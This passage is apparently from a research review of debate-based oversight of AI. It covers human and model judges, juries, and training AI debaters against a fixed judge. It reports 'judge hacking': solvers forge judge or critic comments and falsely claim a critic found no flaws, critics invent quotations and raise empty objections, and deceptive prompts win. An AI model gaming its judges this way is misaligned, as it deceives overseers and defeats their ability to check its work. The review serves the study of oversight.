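Overall, judges were right only about half the time, no better than chance. What they focused on may help explain this. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence for each side before they rule, perhaps with checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges, but they did not test this.

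Noticing the alteration might also help judges. Only 30 percent of them correctly identified the altered side. Those judges had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. However, they identified it after giving their verdicts, so some may just have called the side they had rejected biased.

### Research that confirms the first answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and access to outside sources to help them judge an AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4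 had written to help them check its answer.

Freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less.

Many of the freelancers treated a failure to find any contradiction as confirmation, much as receivers in the laboratory made too little of a sender's silence. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would have led a layperson toward the truth. So the freelancers may often have failed to find the decisive fact, and the experiment can't distinguish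 those cases from ones where they found it but misread it. In a debate, an opponent could at least have told them where to look.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a well-known positive result from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, conversations about the factual knowledge questions were shorter when they ended in a right answer, with 4.5 human messages on average compared with 5.6. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

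That strategy can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 two-choice answers and guesses the rest, getting 70 right on average, while a model gets 75 percent right on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they get 85 right together. But the person has caught none of the model's mistakes on those 60, and the advantage disappears once the model also knows the 40. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear in questions about long stories, where participants seldom had answers of their own.

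In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants one short argument for each answer before they talked to GPT-3.5. These participants were right 73 percent of the time, no better than the model's own 75 percent. The researchers stress that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tried, not to stronger ones such as debates with several rounds. Expert judges might also do better.

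Their comparison is still a harder test than the ones in most debate experiments. They knew of no published case in which people supervising a leading model beat open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it believes. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues provide one, because their consultants had to defend an assigned answer.

### Model judges that already know the facts

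Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows how often six of the models were right when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

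Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training data, so the honest debater could tell them little that was new, while the dishonest debater had many correct beliefs to undermine.

Carro and colleagues created judges that started out wrong by telling models to hold a false belief about the topic but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 percent before the debate to 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. These results are difficult to interpret because a model that keeps the false belief may be following the instruction to hold it rather than misreading the debate.

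Judges in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues had no such instructions, and they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. These approvals made up at least 70 percent of judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and format, even though most of the solutions were correct.

### Would a jury do better?

A debater that learns which mistakes a judge tends to make could win by steering the argument toward them, a tactic researchers call judge hacking. In a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed juries as a possible remedy. According to Carro and colleagues' account of the argument, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. An argument that exploits one juror's blind spot may not work on the others, though adding jurors will not remove a bias they all share.

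Majority voting strengthens whichever way most jurors already lean. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three jurors, 71 percent with seven and 85 percent with 25. If a misleading argument lowers each juror's accuracy to 40 percent, the same juries are right 35, 29 and 15 percent of the time.

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 juries by grouping people who had separately read the same debate. The majority was right in 43 percent of juries before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted in proportion to jurors' confidence, the figures were 46 and 65 percent. Confidence was a useful guide here, since in a larger pool of debate judges, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent among the most confident 28 percent.

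However, the juries often did not overcome a shared false belief. In half of them, most members started with the wrong general belief about the topic. After the debate, only 42 percent of those juries reached the right verdict, compared with 83 percent of the rest.

Discussion among judges did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. When these panels could disagree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer (26 percent) than a wrong one (18 percent).

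Varied panels did better. When seven judges drawn from five different models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent, and those in the minority gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. They did not test voting in varied panels. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements, and a panel might do much worse against a debater that could choose claims to exploit the panel's weaknesses.

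Different models can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors, by the formula for correlated evidence given earlier. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.3 independent votes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on recognizing correct answers. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

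Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge on a panel can distort the usual kind of pooled score without limit, and they propose a more robust way of combining scores. A simple majority vote limits the damage, since a faulty judge has only one vote.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists pooled ratings, confidence weighting and discussion among raters as open research questions. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the debate to allow for some human errors. Bob, the AI that attacks Alice's claim, may mark a small share of all possible questions, say 1 percent, as ones that people get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with his own. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive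 errors on any 1 percent of questions.

Deciding which questions to count is difficult. According to the proposal, trained debaters may ask people very unusual questions, so a low error rate on ordinary ones is not very reassuring. Questions about ultrasonic readings might make up far less than 1 percent of what people are normally asked about bridges, so Bob could mark all of them. An honest Alice who needed such a reading to show that the pin was cracked would then lose, even if the official had read it correctly.

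## Training debaters against a fixed judge

When verdicts serve as training rewards, a judge's mistake affects more than one answer, because the agents learn to do more of whatever won. An agent that argues for closing bridges will learn to look for ultrasonic tests if officials respond to them, but it will also learn to write more if officials tend to side with whoever writes more. Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training could make critics better at this, or it could just teach them other ways to win.

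### Rewards from a weaker model

The most detailed test so far is the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which a critic attacks a solver's answer to a competition-style mathematics problem. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The agents' model began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

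The two agents split each reward according to the judge's eight votes, so the critic gains from every vote against the solver, even when the solver is right. The judge votes only on whether the final answer is right, and does not see the private reasoning both agents do before writing. Each run limits critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic loses reward in proportion to any excess.

The true answers played no part in these rewards. Kenton and colleagues used them only to check the judge, which they scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

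MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *FN* is the number of right answers it rejects, *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of those answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If the solver learns to make its wrong answers convincing enough that the judge accepts 25 of them, the MCC falls to 0.15. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although it is no better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

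### What the solver learned

| What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Holds up |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the single solver and training on true answers. The gain is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

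After the peak, the single solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, both held up for much longer. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that is still working when they happen to stop. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

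The single solver learned to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would be typed next and counted the possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile, which gave 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, and summing over all possible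 sets gives 704. The solver also wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although this version had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it, and nobody raised the decisive fact about letter 9.

In one debate, the solver's answer depended on a value that the quantities in the problem could never reach. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that at this value an equation had only one real solution, when the problem needed three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

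### What the critic learned

Critics also learned to quibble, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. When a critic objects to nearly everything, an objection alone is little evidence of an error, so the judge has to check what it says.

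Instructions to mislead affected the solver and the critic differently. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it soon learned in training to ignore them and solve the problems. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors. The rewards probably explain the difference. Being right is usually the solver's easiest way to win, but when the solver is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

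In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer text. When that happens, the solver loses whether it is right or wrong, so it can no longer learn much from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented this takeover. At 150 words, critics began to use bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. However, such short limits may leave a critic room to name a subtle error but not to explain it. In the bridge case, 150 words would cover the ultrasonic test and the drawing, but not the load calculation.

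However, more space might not have been enough. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers. The critics learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can evidently recognize a wrong answer and still be unable to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict.

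### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The single solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it had been under the normal judge without a reply. Adding the reply didn't help the normal judge, apparently because it was already resisting hacking.

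The agents did not become more honest. Without a reply, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge believed it despite having both the problem and the solution. With a reply, the solver answered in capital letters and made accusations of its own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A reply lets the solver point out that a quotation is false, which may be enough to make the judge recheck the solution.

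### Critics who won with empty objections

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar design. The team trained Qwen3-30B to solve and criticize problems from MATH, an older and easier collection, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with true answers. But the judge got worse, especially in debates with four turns, because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

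The critics had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by insisting that it was incomplete. In the four-turn version, some first told the judge that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver can improve while this happens because right answers only need to earn more reward on average than wrong ones, as they would if the judge accepted 20 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Anyone who relied on those verdicts, though, would reject four out of five right answers. Developers who want only a better solver might accept this, but a county official who needs a ruling could not.

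Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which give the critic the last word and no reward for being honest about a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates had both features, but their judge's performance did not decline. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own agents were more capable and still had a lot to learn about solving and criticizing harder problems.

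The length of the critiques may also matter. A text of 768 tokens can exceed 500 words, over three times Kenton and colleagues' highest limit. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge slowed the spread of empty objections but did not stop it. The size of the solver's gain is uncertain because their main results come from a single random seed and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

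### Selecting arguments instead of training agents

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by selecting among sampled outputs. For each of 28 programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and sometimes 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every combination. To imitate a better-trained critic, the researchers drew several critiques at random and kept the one that most lowered the judge's score. They chose solutions the same way, keeping those that scored highest after criticism.

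If *N* texts are ranked from worst to best, the best of *n* random draws is the text ranked *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 texts and 10 draws, the top text comes up 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a single draw.

On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the strongest critiques worked hardly any better than using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis posted under the report found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques.

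Kenton and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that the solver and the critic have to train together. The methods may explain the difference. Selection treats each problem separately, so the solver cannot discover a trick that works on all of them. Training can teach the solver such tricks, so a fixed critic may be good enough only until the solver learns to get past it. Gould and colleagues add that their problems may have been too easy, or the selection too mild, to need a better critic. They also say they could have missed a small benefit.

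Tricks that work across problems do seem easy to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the single solver's reward on those problems rose faster. Training on rewards from the judge also carried over to new problems better than training on rewards from true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

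One of Gould and colleagues' examples shows that selecting critics for strength can favor one that leads the judge to the right verdict with a wrong number. A faulty program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a center with two neighbors, the program gives 6. The correct figure is 5, since the first step always reaches one neighbor and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average. Two critics found this case, which exposes the error, but both miscalculated the correct figure. An ordinary critic got 6 and saw no conflict, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. A critic chosen for its strength got 4 and announced that the program had failed, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

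### Evidence that the judge cannot see

An earlier experiment is closer to the problem of private evidence. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to debate about stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote two versions of a speech, played out the debate from each, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts.

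Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. It also led them to quote 96 percent more words from the story, which showed the judge more of the hidden text. Consultants trained in the same way quoted less and repeated themselves, and the judge became no more accurate. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had not trained against, but much of what the consultants learned did not.

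Debate helped judges mostly by giving them evidence for both answers, and direct refutation added little. Judges were right 68 percent of the time after reading one consultant and 77 percent after reading a debate. They were right 75 percent of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

Debaters can still win without informing the judge. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved debaters' prompts over 20 generations by keeping those that won most often, again with stories hidden from the judge. In one run, the prompts that won more also made the judge more accurate. In another, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the run, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

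In the mathematics experiments, the agents and the judge all see the same problem. The solver and the critic are also the same model, so neither has a document that the other lacks. These experiments can therefore show whether a judge stays useful as the agents become more persuasive, but not whether an agent will reveal a page that only it has read, or whether two agents will combine the test result and the drawing.

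The failures are more likely than the successes to carry over to private evidence. A judge that believed invented quotations from a solution it could read would be even easier to fool about a file it couldn't read, unless software checked the quotations. The problem would also be harder to notice, since the researchers could see the judge's MCC falling only because they knew the answers. Developers could partly solve this by training on files in which they had planted a decisive fact, with each agent seeing only part of the file. They could then record how often the fact appeared in the debate as well as how often the judge was right. If critics won more debates but the planted facts did not come up more often, the critics would probably be learning what persuades the judge rather than how to use the files.
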